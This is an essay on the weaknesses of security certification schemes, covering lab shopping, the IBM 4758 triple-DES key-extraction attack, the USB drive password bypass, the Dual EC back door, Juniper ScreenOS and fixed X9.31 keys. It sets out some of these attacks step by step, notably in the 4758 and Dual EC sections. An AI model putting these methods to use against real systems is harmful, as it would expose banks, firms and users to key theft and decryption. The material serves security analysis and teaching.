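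APACS denied that the evaluations were defective and kept the devices in use. It said that tampering was harder than the researchers had described, that criminals had simpler methods, and that the number of compromised terminals in Britain was minimal. Whatever the amount of fraud, the demonstration that the device did not meet its protection profile is hard to dispute. The researchers knew of two criminal cases in which the defendants were accused of stealing eight-figure sums. Murdoch and colleagues later added that criminals had been carrying out similar attacks on the i3300 before the study appeared. Neither side said how many terminals had been tampered with.

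APACS also refused to name the laboratory or release its report. It said that evaluations had to take place under non-disclosure agreements, and that it knew of no credible evaluation method under which the reports became public. GCHQ told the researchers the opposite: for products certified under Common Criteria, publication is a condition of recognition between countries. (What governments actually publish is the certifier's shorter report.)

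Nobody had certified the Ingenico terminal under Common Criteria. A laboratory with a Common Criteria licence had evaluated it, but no certifier had reviewed the laboratory's work, and GCHQ did not know of the terminal. APACS had approved it on the basis of the laboratory's secret report and therefore called it "Common Criteria evaluated". GCHQ did not object to this phrase and would have acted only against a false claim that the terminal was "certified".

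Few shopkeepers or cardholders would be likely to notice the difference. According to Murdoch and colleagues, vendors still claimed that such devices were certified. Banks also cited certification in disputes with customers over withdrawals, often without disclosing the reports. Without the reports, the customer could not find out what the laboratory had left untested, and an independent expert had nothing to examine.

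Secrecy also protected the laboratory, because a certifier can't easily discipline a laboratory for an evaluation it doesn't know about. APACS said that any decision about the laboratory's licence was up to the certifier that had issued it, but would not say which country that certifier was in.

GCHQ maintained that a certifier's direct involvement in each evaluation would "counter any tendency for such a 'race to the bottom'". Drimer and colleagues thought their findings contradicted this, but no certifier took part in the case, so it is not a fair test of GCHQ's claim. It does show how a licensed laboratory's work can go wrong without supervision, and how easily others can use the scheme's name. The researchers never learned how the vendor chose the laboratory, so they could not show that the vendor had looked for a lenient one.

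### The incentive argument

The case for expecting lenient evaluations therefore rests mainly on reasoning about incentives. A vendor needs the certificate to sell its product. It spends time and money answering each extra question from the laboratory, and a serious finding may force a redesign. If two laboratories can deliver the same certificate, the vendor has good reason to prefer the less demanding one.

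Buyers cannot tell how strict a laboratory was, so they cannot correct for this by paying more for products that a strict one evaluated. Anderson and Fuloria explain the problem with the economist George Akerlof's example of a town with 100 used cars for sale. Half are reliable and worth $2,000, and the other half are worth $1,000, but only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will not pay the full price for a car that may be bad, so owners of good cars withdraw them and the price falls towards $1,000. Certification is supposed to solve this problem, but if all certificates look alike, buyers face the same uncertainty about the laboratories.

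A laboratory gets no reward for being strict, and it must relax its standards or lose customers. Each laboratory that relaxes puts pressure on the rest to do the same. The main check on this is the threat of losing a licence.

Certifiers have reasons not to carry out a threat to revoke a laboratory's licence. Revocation casts doubt on every certificate that rests on the laboratory's work, and may send evaluation business abroad. Anderson and Fuloria give an example from the late 1990s, when Britain and Germany were resisting French proposals for digital tachographs, the devices that record lorry drivers' hours, because they considered the proposals insecure. The French wrote a protection profile that suited their own industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. The British government then accepted the French design rather than attack the work of a laboratory it had licensed.

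Anderson and Fuloria also compare the laboratories to the companies that sell A-level examinations to English schools. Schools choose the examination they expect to be easiest. The government regulates all the companies, so universities are reluctant to treat one company's grades as worth less than another's. Recognition between countries has a similar effect on certificates.

The argument is most persuasive where the people harmed by a failure have no say in the purchase. Most shops got their terminals from their bank, and many banks offered only one make. The banks saved perhaps $1 a card on 70 million accounts by choosing cards without PIN encryption, while customers who complained of fraud were often told they must have been careless with their PIN. For a time, large merchants could punish a bad supplier. After a fraud in 2006, Shell withdrew the chip terminals from its British fuel stations,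 and their vendor sold its terminal business to Verifone. By 2008 Ingenico and Verifone appeared to control most of the terminal market, so merchants had less choice and depended more on certification.

Anderson and Fuloria wrote in 2009 that they knew of no laboratory that had ever lost its licence, however many flaws later turned up in products it had evaluated. They suggested that serious authorities would punish a laboratory from time to time as a warning to the others. Murdoch and colleagues still knew of no case in 2012. These statements cover only what a small, overlapping group of authors had come across, and do not show whether any certifier has suspended or revoked a licence since. The absence of known revocations could also mean that the threat works. The authors thought this unlikely, since they knew of several evaluations from the 1990s that were plainly mistaken and had not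 led to any laboratory losing its licence.

### Evidence for lab shopping

Much of the evidence that vendors shop for lenient laboratories is testimony. Murdoch and colleagues reported that laboratories with high standards complained that those standards lost them business. This is direct evidence on a key step of the argument, but the laboratories have an interest in saying so, and Murdoch and colleagues give no names or figures. Other writers often repeat the claim without adding evidence. For instance, *Exploring Security Economics in IoT Standardization Efforts* (2018) relies on earlier investigations when it states that vendors often prefer laboratories with relaxed evaluations.

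Anderson and Fuloria add that the promoters of a national medical database in Iceland picked a laboratory with little relevant expertise to evaluate their security target. The security target listed ordinary protections such as passwords and audit logs, but left out the harder problem of what someone could infer about a patient from permitted queries. This fits the theory, though the promoters may have had other reasons for their choice.

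Vendors' own accounts are more mixed. *Vendor Viewpoints (from a Lab)*, by Ken Hake of the testing company atsec, summarises what vendors told the company about choosing a national scheme. Time was a major concern, and several wanted quicker or cheaper evaluations. One vendor, however, had taken a more difficult route because its customers wanted a particular assurance level. Another had its product evaluated in one place but got certificates from two schemes, because one required exact conformance and the other allowed it to go further. Fortinet's two certificates for FortiOS likewise suggest that vendors choose schemes partly for the markets they give access to.

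Hake does not name or count the vendors, and a vendor looking for a lenient evaluation would be unlikely to tell a laboratory so. But the incentive argument applies even to vendors that do not want leniency. As Hake points out, lower cost comes from less work, and less work means less scrutiny. A vendor that shops only for speed can still end up with a weaker evaluation. An evaluation can also be faster without any reduction in testing. The Swedish certifier, for example, saves the vendor time by agreeing in advance on dates for its comments on each of the laboratory's reports.

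The most detailed recent data come from outside Common Criteria and FIPS 140. *“Belt and suspenders” or “just red tape”?*, a study by Mandal, Ami and colleagues from computer scientist Adwait Nadkarni's group, examined phone apps that control household devices such as cameras and air conditioners. All 11 apps had certificates from ioXt, an industry alliance that runs a security standard and tests products against it. The researchers took the apps apart and looked for ten common mistakes in the use of cryptography. They found 35 vulnerabilities in 9 of the 11 certified apps, and 22 vulnerabilities in 8 of a comparable group of 11 uncertified apps.

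Some of the flaws were serious. One app accepted any digital certificate when users created accounts or logged in, which would let an attacker on the network steal their passwords. The app from Tuya, a large supplier of software for connected devices, contained code that appeared to request a strong form of encryption but changed letters in the name as it ran, so that it requested a weak one. The researchers concluded that someone had written the code this way to evade compliance checks. In 6 of the 9 vulnerable apps, the latest version was at least as vulnerable as the certified one.

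Mandal and colleagues blame an arrangement in which vendors pay the laboratory and consumers have almost no part, but the vagueness of the standard could also explain their results. They could not establish that any of the apps broke the standard, because it contained phrases such as "where possible" and left much to the tester's discretion. A strict laboratory could therefore have passed the same apps. The samples are also small, and they caution that their comparison may not hold for other apps. In an interview summarised by Business of Tech, Nadkarni said that the labels on certified products do not reflect real technical evaluation. According to the summary, laboratories also often compete on speed and convenience. These claims are informed opinion and carry less weight than the app tests.

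Anderson and Fuloria cite a 2006 study by the economist Ben Edelman of websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be malicious as sites chosen at random. A dishonest operator could buy the seal for less than it would cost to reform its site. This is evidence that a lax certificate attracts bad products, but it does not show how sellers choose between competing laboratories.

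The paper *sec-certs* (2023) states that in Common Criteria itself, payment by vendors gives laboratories an incentive to certify products that should not pass. Its statistical finding is about a different question. For most of the types of assurance requirement it examined, stricter requirements went with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities.

None of these studies isolates the effect of the vendor paying the laboratory. A good test would take similar products under the same requirements, send some to laboratories the vendors chose and others to laboratories assigned at random, and compare the flaws each group missed. Certification records cannot provide this comparison, because vendors choose the laboratory throughout both schemes. A comparison with the older American system, in which government engineers evaluated the products, would not isolate the effect either, because the products,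 requirements and known attacks have all changed since then.

### What might keep laboratories honest

The certifier's review, on which GCHQ relied, makes it harder for a laboratory to skip required work. But the certifier mostly sees what the laboratory wrote down. If the evaluators never tried a paperclip, their report may contain nothing to question. Recognition between countries also lets the vendor choose among certifiers, so the incentive argument applies to certifiers too, especially where the certifier is a private company that depends on fees.

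Accreditation audits provide a second check, but Mandal and colleagues object that they examine procedures and facilities under the laboratory standard ISO 17025, not how good a laboratory is at finding vulnerabilities. An audit can expose missing equipment or poor records, but a laboratory could pass it and still search for flaws without much imagination. Auditors could learn more by giving several laboratories the same product with known flaws and comparing the results.

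A laboratory might also have commercial reasons to do good work. Vendors return with new versions, and the certifier is less likely to send back a competent laboratory's reports. In interviews for *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), most participants stressed the trust that vendors and evaluators build up over time. Trust can improve an evaluation, because a vendor that fears leaks to its competitors will be slow to hand over its source code. One participant's laboratory kept encrypted copies of vendors' code in case of a court dispute, which suggests it thought it might have to defend its work. But a laboratory that hopes for a vendor's next contract has a reason not to upset that vendor. The interviews do not show which effect is stronger.

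Prescribed tests, such as those NIAP now requires, leave a laboratory less room to be lenient. Even with such tests, an evaluator might have had to come up with the idea of pushing a wire through an expansion slot.

Drimer and colleagues proposed changing the incentives by rewarding anyone who found and responsibly disclosed a vulnerability in a certified product on which the public had to rely. The reward would be $10,000 per vulnerability at EAL3 and $100,000 at EAL4. The certifier would pay it, so a careless laboratory would cost its own regulator money, and the certifier could in turn require vendors to post a bond. Drimer and colleagues also wanted certifiers to register "Common Criteria" as a trademark and take action against anyone who used it without full certification. Rewards would uncover flaws only after a product was on sale, but they would fund open evaluation, which was very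 rare. More than 200 types of PIN entry device had been on sale in Europe, and the researchers knew of no open evaluation of any of them before their own. Merchants had been afraid to help in case their banks retaliated.

Murdoch and colleagues suggested that manufacturers should perhaps not be free to choose the laboratory, or the type and level of certification, when people other than the system's owner have to rely on the result. Anderson and Fuloria were more optimistic about industrial control systems, the equipment that runs power stations and refineries. The owner of a plant understands the equipment, buys enough of it to make demands of suppliers, and is liable for damage if a saboteur gets in. Shell, for example, had agreed with the testing company Wurldtech to push for Wurldtech's certificates in its requirements for suppliers.

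## The IBM 4758 and encrypted USB drives: flaws outside the tested boundary

In 2001 and 2009, researchers broke two kinds of product with FIPS 140 certificates by exploiting flaws in software that the validation did not cover. The first was the IBM 4758, a device in which banks kept their encryption keys, and the second was a group of encrypted USB drives from Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim. In the Ingenico case, by contrast, the laboratory missed a weakness in the device it was supposed to test.

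### A level 4 device and its banking software

The IBM 4758 is a card that fits inside a PC and performs cryptography for it without revealing the keys. It cost around $4,000, according to *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, a 2001 University of Cambridge website by Mike Bond and Richard Clayton. The electronics sit in resin behind a protective membrane, with sensors for temperature and X-rays. If anyone pierces the membrane, the card erases its secrets almost instantly. In November 1998 it received the first FIPS 140 certificate at level 4 overall, according to Dartmouth's *FIPS 140-1 Validation Certificates*.

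That certificate covered the hardware and the two lowest of the four software layers described in IBM's *Security Policy* (1998). IBM had the third layer, the operating system, validated separately. The top layer was for applications, and banks used it to run IBM's Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), a set of commands for handling keys and PINs.

| Part of the IBM 4758 (first model) | Function | FIPS 140-1 validation by 2001 |
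|---|---|---|
| Hardware and software layers 0 and 1 | Protect secrets, check and load other software | Level 4, November 1998 |
| Software layer 2 | Operating system | Level 3, November 2000 |
| Software layer 3, with the CCA | Commands for keys and PINs | None |

IBM supplied the CCA free with the card. In a brochure for later models, IBM offered it as software to load "into the FIPS 140-1 certified Coprocessor", which was accurate but easy to misread.

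The CCA was supposed to ensure that no single employee could learn a sensitive key. Suppose a bank's head office needs to share a new key with a branch. The card at head office generates two random values and prints each on a sealed form. Two security officers carry the forms to the branch, where each types in one value. The branch's card combines the values into the key, which neither officer knows. The CCA let a user export the key from the card, but only encrypted under another key that was also supposed to be secret.

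### Bond's attack

The keys were for triple-DES. DES, the American encryption standard of the 1970s, has a 56-bit key, so an attacker who tries every possibility needs at most 2^56 trials, or about 72 million billion. By 2001, cheap equipment could do this. Triple-DES uses two DES keys, A and B. It encrypts the data with A, decrypts the result with B, and encrypts again with A. The combined key has 112 bits, so trying every possibility would take about 2^112 trials.

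If A and B are the same, the decryption in the middle cancels the first encryption, leaving a single DES encryption. The designers of triple-DES intended this so that new equipment could communicate with old. The CCA could generate keys in which A and B were the same, called replicate keys, but it was not supposed to release a full 112-bit key protected by a 56-bit one.

Bond (2001), in *Attacks on Cryptoprocessor Transaction Sets*, showed how to get round this restriction. The CCA stored most keys outside the card in encrypted form, and it did not bind the two halves of a key together. It recorded whether something was a left or a right half, but not which left half belonged with which right half. An attacker could therefore proceed as follows:

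1. Have the card generate two replicate keys, AA and BB, of the type that may encrypt other keys for export.
2. Find A and B by trying all possible DES keys. Each search takes at most 2^56 trials, so the two together take at most 2^57.
3. Swap the encrypted halves to make the key AB. The card treats it as a proper triple-DES key, although the attacker knows its value.
4. Have the card export its other keys under AB, and decrypt them on an ordinary computer.

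The attacker can find the two halves one after the other, so the total number of trials is the sum of the trials for each half, not the product. This takes 2^57 trials instead of 2^112, a reduction by a factor of 2^55, or about 36 million billion.

Bond reduced the work further by searching for many keys at once. The attacker has the card generate 2^16 (65,536) keys and encrypt the same test value under each. The attacker then encrypts that value under trial keys and compares each result with all 65,536 from the card. A match reveals one of the card's keys. The attacker can expect to find one key after about 2^40 trials and two after about 2^41. Bond estimated that a home PC could make 2^40 trials in a few days.

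The paper did not produce a working attack, as *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design* notes, but Bond and Clayton built one later that year. They used a $995 circuit board to search for the keys. The card would not encrypt a test value directly under an export key, so they first found an ordinary data key and then had the card export it under 16,384 replicate keys. This gave them a known value to use in a second search, for an export key. The attack took about 20 minutes alone with the card and two days of computing.

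The attacker needed an insider's permissions. By the University of Cambridge site's estimate, three or four people in a bank would have them, though someone else might steal one of their passwords. Most banks calculated a customer's original PIN by encrypting the account number under a secret key, so anyone who had that key could work out the PINs for thousands of accounts.

According to slides from the University of Cambridge, IBM did nothing after Bond's first results in November 2000 or after the paper in May 2001, and it called the attack infeasible in realistic systems when the BBC covered it in November 2001. In February 2002 IBM released a new version of the CCA that separated the job of entering parts of a key from the job of approving the finished key, and blocked the export of full triple-DES keys under replicate ones. Customers who wanted the new version for other reasons could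 switch the fixes off.

Arnold (2002) pointed out in *Re*, a mailing-list reply from an IBM address, that nobody had reported a real attack by this method. That is weak evidence that none had happened, since the attack would leave no trace and a bank would learn of it only when customers complained about missing money.

Bond and Clayton wrote that "we haven't broken the FIPS validation", because the validation had never included the CCA. They asked what a validation was worth to a bank if it could leave out the commands the bank used to operate the product.

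### The password check on the USB drives

In December 2009 the German security firm SySS published a way to read encrypted USB drives within seconds without the password. IEEE Spectrum's *FIPS 140-2 Certified Flash Drives Have Security Flaw* lists affected models from SanDisk, Verbatim and Kingston, and reports that all three companies confirmed the problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cracked USB drives show NIST certification is not so secure* says all of them were certified to FIPS 140-2 level 2, but Nextgov's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* (2010) names only SanDisk and Verbatim models as certified.

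The drives encrypted files with AES, the successor to DES, using a 256-bit key. When a customer plugged in a drive, a program stored on it ran on the customer's computer and asked for a password. The program checked the password and, if it was right, sent the drive a string of characters that unlocked the files. The string was always the same, whatever password the customer had chosen. Without breaking the encryption, SySS wrote a tool that altered the program in memory so that it sent the string after any password.

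The program checked the password on a computer that a thief would control. In a safer design, the drive would have checked the password, or the key to the files would have depended on it. The thief would then have gained nothing by altering the program.

The validated module was much smaller than the product. SanDisk's consisted of a controller chip and a small memory chip, according to a copy of the validation record at Cryptsoft. The program that checked the password was outside the module, although the drive's casing was labelled "Cruzer Enterprise FIPS Edition". NIST's *Certificate #929* (2008) lists a similar Kingston module and describes its user authentication as "independent of the host software and hardware". The certificate does not link the module to particular drives, but the affected models lacked this independence.

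SanDisk's drive had also passed a Common Criteria evaluation at EAL2, with an added procedure for handling flaws. The certificate was less than three months old when SySS published. Leiwo and Hendrie (2009), in *SanDisk Cruzer Enterprise FIPS edition Security Target*, put the password program outside the target of evaluation and wrote that the device "only receives input" from it. They described the device as comparing a hash of that input with a stored value, which may well have been true, but the comparison protected nothing if the input never changed. They set some rules for customers, such as initialising the drive on a trusted computer, but listed their assumptions about its surroundings as "None".

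According to the Australasian Information Security Evaluation Program's *Certification Report* (2009), evaluators at the laboratory, stratsec, could not test the login and logout functions through the drive's programming interface because their development kit was for older hardware. They still concluded that the drive would resist an attacker with basic attack potential. The certifier advised customers to order the drives in sealed boxes of 20 to guard against tampering during delivery.

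### How the vendors and NIST responded

Kingston recalled its affected drives, while SanDisk and Verbatim issued software updates. Verbatim said the problem was only in the application on the host computer. That is doubtful, because the drive itself accepted a fixed string as proof that someone had typed the right password. Replacing the application would help only if the drive also stopped accepting the old string.

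NIST made a similar distinction in January 2010, when it told Nextgov that the source of the vulnerability appeared to be the software authorising decryption, "rather than the cryptographic module certified by NIST". At that point it had not revoked the certificates, but it was considering whether to change the certification process. NIST was right about what it had certified, but few customers would have made this distinction. Schneier (2010), in *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked*, thought most people reasoned, "This crypto thingy is certified, so it must be secure."

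The boundary stayed in much the same place. In a June 2011 security policy for the Cruzer, SanDisk (2011) still excluded the files on the part of the drive that appears to the computer as a CD, where the password program had been, because, it said, they could not compromise the module's security. That could be true of a redesigned drive, but the same assumption had failed in 2009.

In February 2011, *Programmed Insecurity* (Deeg, Eichelmann and Schreiber, 2011) described a drive from another manufacturer, Trek, that also left the password check to the host computer. The drive sent the computer its stored password, with the first eight characters in a trivially reversible code and the rest in plain text. Trek fixed the flaw after SySS reported it.

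### Why sound parts can make an unsound system

The USB drives were secure only if three conditions held. The module had to unlock only when it received the right string, the program had to send that string only after the user entered the right password, and there had to be no other way to send it. Testing the module and the program separately could confirm the first two conditions but not the third. The third could not hold for a stolen drive, because the thief could run any program.

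The 4758 is a less clear example, because the CCA was supposed to stop a lone insider and did not. Its commands still worked as IBM had specified them. Generating a replicate key and exporting one key under another were both legitimate operations, but using them in sequence on a key with swapped halves was dangerous. A laboratory that tested each command separately could therefore have passed them all. The tamper protection did not help, because the card released the keys in response to permitted commands.

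The Ware Report had warned about this in 1970. Its task force doubted that tests could "adequately establish the integrity of boundaries" to justify allowing an uncertified part into a system, and it advised more caution for more sensitive information. Murdoch and colleagues wrote in 2012 that there was still no general way to reason about systems built from parts of differing trustworthiness, though researchers had made progress with some kinds of system, such as cryptographic protocols.

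### Certifying a design and certifying an installation

The Ware Report proposed separate certificates for designs and installations. Design certification would establish that a system's safeguards worked and that they "collectively constitute acceptable controls". Each production model would then need only a check that the safeguards were present and working. Installation certification would repeat such checks on the installed equipment and its communication links, and would assess whether the customer's procedures supported the technical safeguards.

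An inspection of this kind could have helped a bank with a 4758. The inspector would have asked who could combine key parts and whether anyone could be alone with the card for 20 minutes. Tighter rules on either point would have made the attack harder, even if the inspector knew nothing about swapped halves. Bond was disappointed that such devices depended so heavily on procedures, when tamper-resistant hardware should have reduced the need for them. Visa and Mastercard run schemes that include some checks on installations, but according to Murdoch and colleagues they do not publish the results.

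Certifying installations would have done little for the USB drives, because customers encrypt portable drives in case they get lost, and a lost drive is no longer in an inspected office. The failure was in the design of the drives. FIPS 140 certified the design of a component, whereas Ware's task force had asked whether all the safeguards of a system were adequate together.

### The defence of narrow boundaries

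A laboratory has to limit what it tests. SanDisk's drive worked with versions of Windows from 2000 to Vista, and nobody could test it with every computer and program a customer might use. A small module is cheaper to examine thoroughly, its certificate stays valid when the software around it changes, and several products can share it. IBM made a similar argument for the 4758, which it presented as a platform for other developers. It argued that they would need to document and validate only their own software, and could aim for whatever level they required because the platform was validated at level 4.

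This is a good reason to validate the platform first, but that approach works only if someone then validates the software that runs on it. IBM had the operating system validated but not the CCA, which banks relied on to control their keys. Smart-card schemes offer composite certificates, in which the software evaluation builds on an earlier evaluation of the chip. Validating the CCA as well would have cost more and might still have missed Bond's attack, because the flaw was in IBM's specification, which the software followed.

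Cost is a much weaker excuse for the USB drives. The password program was small, came with the product and had one main task. A laboratory could have found the flaw even without including the program in the module. If it had recorded what the computer sent to unlock the drive, changed the password, and recorded again, it would have seen two identical strings.

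## Dual EC and other random number generators: when the standard is at fault

The USB drives failed because of software outside the validated module. A random number generator is normally inside the module, and laboratories test it against a detailed specification. That testing does not help if the specification is unsafe or leaves out something important. The best-known example is Dual EC DRBG, a generator that the NSA designed and NIST approved in 2006.

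### What a laboratory can test

Cryptographic products need random numbers for keys, which must stay secret, and for nonces, which make each session different and are often sent unencrypted. A product usually generates both with one deterministic algorithm. The algorithm starts from a short secret seed and keeps an internal state, from which it calculates each output and the next state. Anyone who learns the state can calculate every later output, including the keys, so an attacker who can work out the state from a nonce does not need to break the encryption.

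Because the algorithm is deterministic, a laboratory can run it from a published seed and compare the output with known answers. This catches programming errors, but neither this test nor statistical testing shows that the real seed will be secret or that nobody can work backwards from the output. *Verified Correctness and Security of mbedTLS HMAC-DRBG* (2017) points out that someone who knows the details of an implementation may be able to predict numbers that look random to everyone else.

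A random number generator conforms to a standard if it computes what the standard specifies, and it is secure if attackers cannot predict its output. Conformance is good evidence of security only when the standard is sound and covers everything that matters.

### How the Dual EC back door works

In cryptography, an elliptic curve is a finite set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation, with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Multiplying a point P by a whole number s means adding s copies of P together. Computers can calculate sP quickly even when s has 256 bits, but nobody has published a practical way to recover s from P and sP on the curves in the standard.

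Dual EC uses a curve and two public points on it, P and Q. If x(...) stands for the x-coordinate of a point and s is the current state, the generator calculates:

- output: x(sQ), without its first 16 bits
- next state: x(sP)

On the commonest curve, an x-coordinate has 32 bytes, so the generator reveals 30 of them.

NIST's standard included values for both points. P was the curve's usual starting point, but Shumow and Ferguson pointed out in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90* that the standard did not explain where Q came from. The curve has a prime number of points, so there is always some number d for which P = dQ. Calculating d from P and Q is infeasible, but a designer who picks a secret number e and publishes Q = eP can easily calculate d, which is the inverse of e modulo the number of points.

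Someone who knows d can attack the generator as follows:

1. Take 30 bytes of output, for example from a nonce, and try all 65,536 possible values of the two missing bytes. For each value that fits the curve's equation, calculate the point, which is a candidate for sQ.
2. Multiply the candidate by d. If it is the right one, the result is d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.
3. Take the x-coordinate of the result, which is the generator's next state.
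4. Calculate the output that would follow from this state, and discard the candidate if it does not match what the device sends next.

The equation gives two points for each x-coordinate, one the negative of the other, but both lead to the same next state. Each missing byte, however, multiplies the attacker's work by 256. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) puts the practical minimum at about 26 known bytes.

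### From the first warnings to withdrawal

Shumow and Ferguson of Microsoft presented the attack at the Crypto conference in August 2007. The cryptography company Certicom had noticed it earlier and had applied for patents on ways to exploit Dual EC and ways to prevent such an attack. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a page by researchers who studied the generator, the filings show that Certicom knew of the back door by 2005 and that the NSA had heard about it by then. One application became public in July 2006, a month after NIST published the standard.

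NIST knew about the problem too. In slides from December 2013, NIST traced the problem to a meeting of X9, a committee that writes standards for the American financial industry, and confirmed that P and Q ultimately came from the designers at the NSA. The committee responded by including a procedure for generating other points, but kept the NSA's as the default. Dual EC was also the default generator in BSAFE, a cryptographic library from the security company RSA, as *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) recounts.

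The default points stayed in place for six years after the talk. On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times* used documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, to report that the agency had engineered a weakness into a 2006 standard. The report did not name Dual EC, but its description matched. NIST withdrew its recommendation of the generator that month. In a statement quoted in *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation* (2016), it acknowledged that the standard had not described where the points came from and that recent comments had "called into question" their trustworthiness. RSA warned developers on 19 September against using Dual EC, its own default generator, according to an update to *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013). NIST removed the generator from the standard in June 2015.

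The public evidence does not quite confirm that the NSA planted the back door on purpose, although *Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025) treats the leaks as confirmation. Cohney, Green and Heninger (2018) note in *Practical state recovery attacks against legacy RNG implementations* that nobody has published the source document naming Dual EC and that outsiders cannot verify the allegation. The mathematics does prove that the designer could have kept d, and Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) write in *Dual EC* that the designer "could have easily chosen the parameters" in this way.

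A correct implementation of Dual EC could pass validation because it did what the standard specified. The standard supplied the default points, so a laboratory had no grounds to reject an implementation that used them. The laboratory could not have calculated d or found out whether anyone at the NSA had it. A vendor could generate its own points instead, but then its customers had to trust it not to have kept the corresponding d.

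### Juniper's ScreenOS

Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, did use its own Q. In October 2008 it added Dual EC to ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen devices. These devices run virtual private networks (VPNs), which carry encrypted traffic between offices over the internet. In December 2015 Juniper announced that an internal review had found unauthorised code that could let an attacker decrypt VPN connections.

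Checkoway and colleagues reverse-engineered dozens of versions of ScreenOS. Before the releases of August and September 2012, someone had broken into Juniper's source code and replaced Juniper's Q with another. The intruder had also changed the stored answer that the device used to test its Dual EC code, so the altered generator still passed, and its output looked as random as before. Official releases contained the intruder's Q for about three years.

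After NIST withdrew its recommendation of Dual EC in 2013, Juniper told customers that ScreenOS was safe for two reasons. ScreenOS used its own Q, and it used Dual EC only to seed another generator, ANSI X9.31, which produced the numbers the device used. If the second claim had been true, no attacker would have seen the raw Dual EC output.

In fact X9.31 never ran in the default configuration. The main function was meant to fill a 32-byte buffer with X9.31 output, eight bytes at a time, using a counter to track its position. It first called a second function to get a new seed from Dual EC. That function put the Dual EC output in the same buffer and left the same counter at 32. The main function therefore treated the buffer as full, skipped X9.31 and returned the Dual EC output. Several experienced researchers missed this bug even though they knew the function probably contained one.

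Another change in the 2008 release made the attack practical. Juniper lengthened the nonces in its VPN handshake from 20 bytes to 32, and each now contained 30 bytes from a single Dual EC point. With only 20 bytes, an attacker would have had to guess 12 more, which have 2^96 possible values. The device also usually generated a connection's nonce before its secret key, so an attacker could often calculate the key from that nonce alone.

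To test this, Checkoway and colleagues bought a Juniper device, installed a Q for which they knew d, and set up three kinds of VPN connection. They decrypted all three, using only the recorded packets of each connection. For one kind, an attacker also needs a password that the two ends share, but these passwords are often weak.

The FIPS certificate for ScreenOS listed X9.31 as the random number generator, so the accredited laboratory had missed that the product never used it. Known-answer tests would not necessarily have shown this, because the X9.31 routine could give correct answers when a tester called it directly. ScreenOS also included checks for repeated X9.31 output, meant for FIPS, but in the code that Checkoway and colleagues reconstructed, these checks never ran. Checkoway and colleagues suggest that laboratories trace where the final output comes from, or measure which parts of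 the code run.

The weakness was already there in 2008, before the intrusion that has attracted most of the attention. As far as Checkoway and colleagues could tell, Juniper's own engineers had introduced it. Juniper has never explained how it generated its original Q, so nobody outside the company can tell whether someone could read its customers' traffic before 2012. Its first repair, in 2015, restored that Q. The company agreed to remove Dual EC only after the press covered the research.

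### Fixed keys in ANSI X9.31

The generator that Juniper thought it was using had a flaw of its own. ANSI X9.31, a design first published in 1985, uses a cipher with a key K that never changes. If E stands for encryption under K, T for the current time, V for the state and ⊕ for combining two numbers bit by bit, each step calculates:

- output: R = E(E(T) ⊕ V)
- next state: E(R ⊕ E(T))

Anyone who knows K can reverse the first line by decrypting R and combining the result with E(T), which gives V. The attacker does not know the exact time, but can try every microsecond in a plausible range and check each guess against a second block of output. Unlike the Dual EC attack, this attack also reveals earlier outputs, because the attacker can run the generator backwards.

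The cryptographer John Kelsey and his colleagues described this weakness in 1998. The design is safe if K is unpredictable and secret, but NIST's specification for the AES version required only "a 128 bit key" reserved for generating random numbers, and included no instructions for choosing it. A vendor could put the same key in every unit it sold without violating the specification.

Cohney and colleagues looked for vendors that had done so in the public FIPS security policies for 682 certificates from 288 vendors. The policies of 127 vendors did not mention the key, and those of 149 described methods that the researchers counted as safe. The policies of the remaining 12, which covered 40 product lines, described what appeared to be a fixed key. Cisco's policy for its Aironet wireless equipment described the key as "statically stored in the code". The true number of vendors with fixed keys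 could be higher, since some of the 127 may use them, or lower, since a policy may describe a key that differs from unit to unit. One of the 12 vendors, Neopost, stored its key in tamper-protected memory, where an attacker would have trouble reaching it.

The researchers could get the software for only one of the products, version 4 of FortiOS, an ancestor of the firewall software described at the start. According to its security policy, the key was "generated external to the module". The key was in fact an example from NIST's published test data, and it was the same in both copies the researchers examined. With it they could decrypt a recorded VPN connection in about four minutes on a modern computer, according to *The DUHK Attack*, the study's website, by Cohney, Heninger and Green. Their internet scans found at least 23,000 devices running a vulnerable version. Most of these exposed an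 administration page, and the researchers recovered VPN keys from only a handful, but an ordinary VPN often does not respond to unknown computers, so a scan would miss it. Fortinet had dropped X9.31 from version 5 in 2012, and it patched version 4 in November 2016.

Threatpost's *DUHK Attack Exposes Gaps in FIPS Certification* reports that Heninger questioned how a dozen products could pass certification despite a two-decade-old attack. NIST, itself the certifier, gave the researchers several possible reasons: the laboratories' conflict of interest, since vendors pay them, their workload, and the skill of their staff. But even a strict laboratory with no financial conflict would still have struggled to fail these products, because the specification did not prohibit a fixed key.

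### Yubico's self-test

Validation can also lead a vendor to add code that introduces a flaw. Yubico makes YubiKeys, small hardware keys that people plug into a computer to log in or sign documents, and sells a FIPS series alongside its ordinary products. Its *Security advisory YSA-2019-02* (2019) disclosed that on two firmware versions of the FIPS series, the first random numbers after power-up were partly predictable.

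Yubico traced the problem to the "FIPS power-up self-tests", which left predictable data in the buffer that held random numbers. The device used up this data first and then worked normally. Up to 80 bits were predictable, which made little difference to an RSA key of at least 2,048 bits but was serious for ECDSA, a signature method that needs a fresh 256-bit secret for every signature. An attacker who collected several weakened ECDSA signatures could reconstruct the private key.

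No other Yubico product had the flaw, so in this respect a customer was safer with an uncertified key. Yubico was still at fault, because a device can test itself at power-up without leaving the test data where other functions will use it. The firm found the flaw itself in March 2019, released corrected firmware on 30 April and replaced customers' keys. It knew of no attacks. The two affected versions lost their FIPS certification, and the corrected version had to go through certification again.

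### Blaming the scheme for the standard

One defence of validation is that a laboratory has to apply the standard as it stands. If laboratories could reject approved algorithms on their own judgement, vendors would not know what to build, and they could look for a laboratory that accepted the algorithm they had chosen. Testing firms are also not the best judges of disputes among cryptographers.
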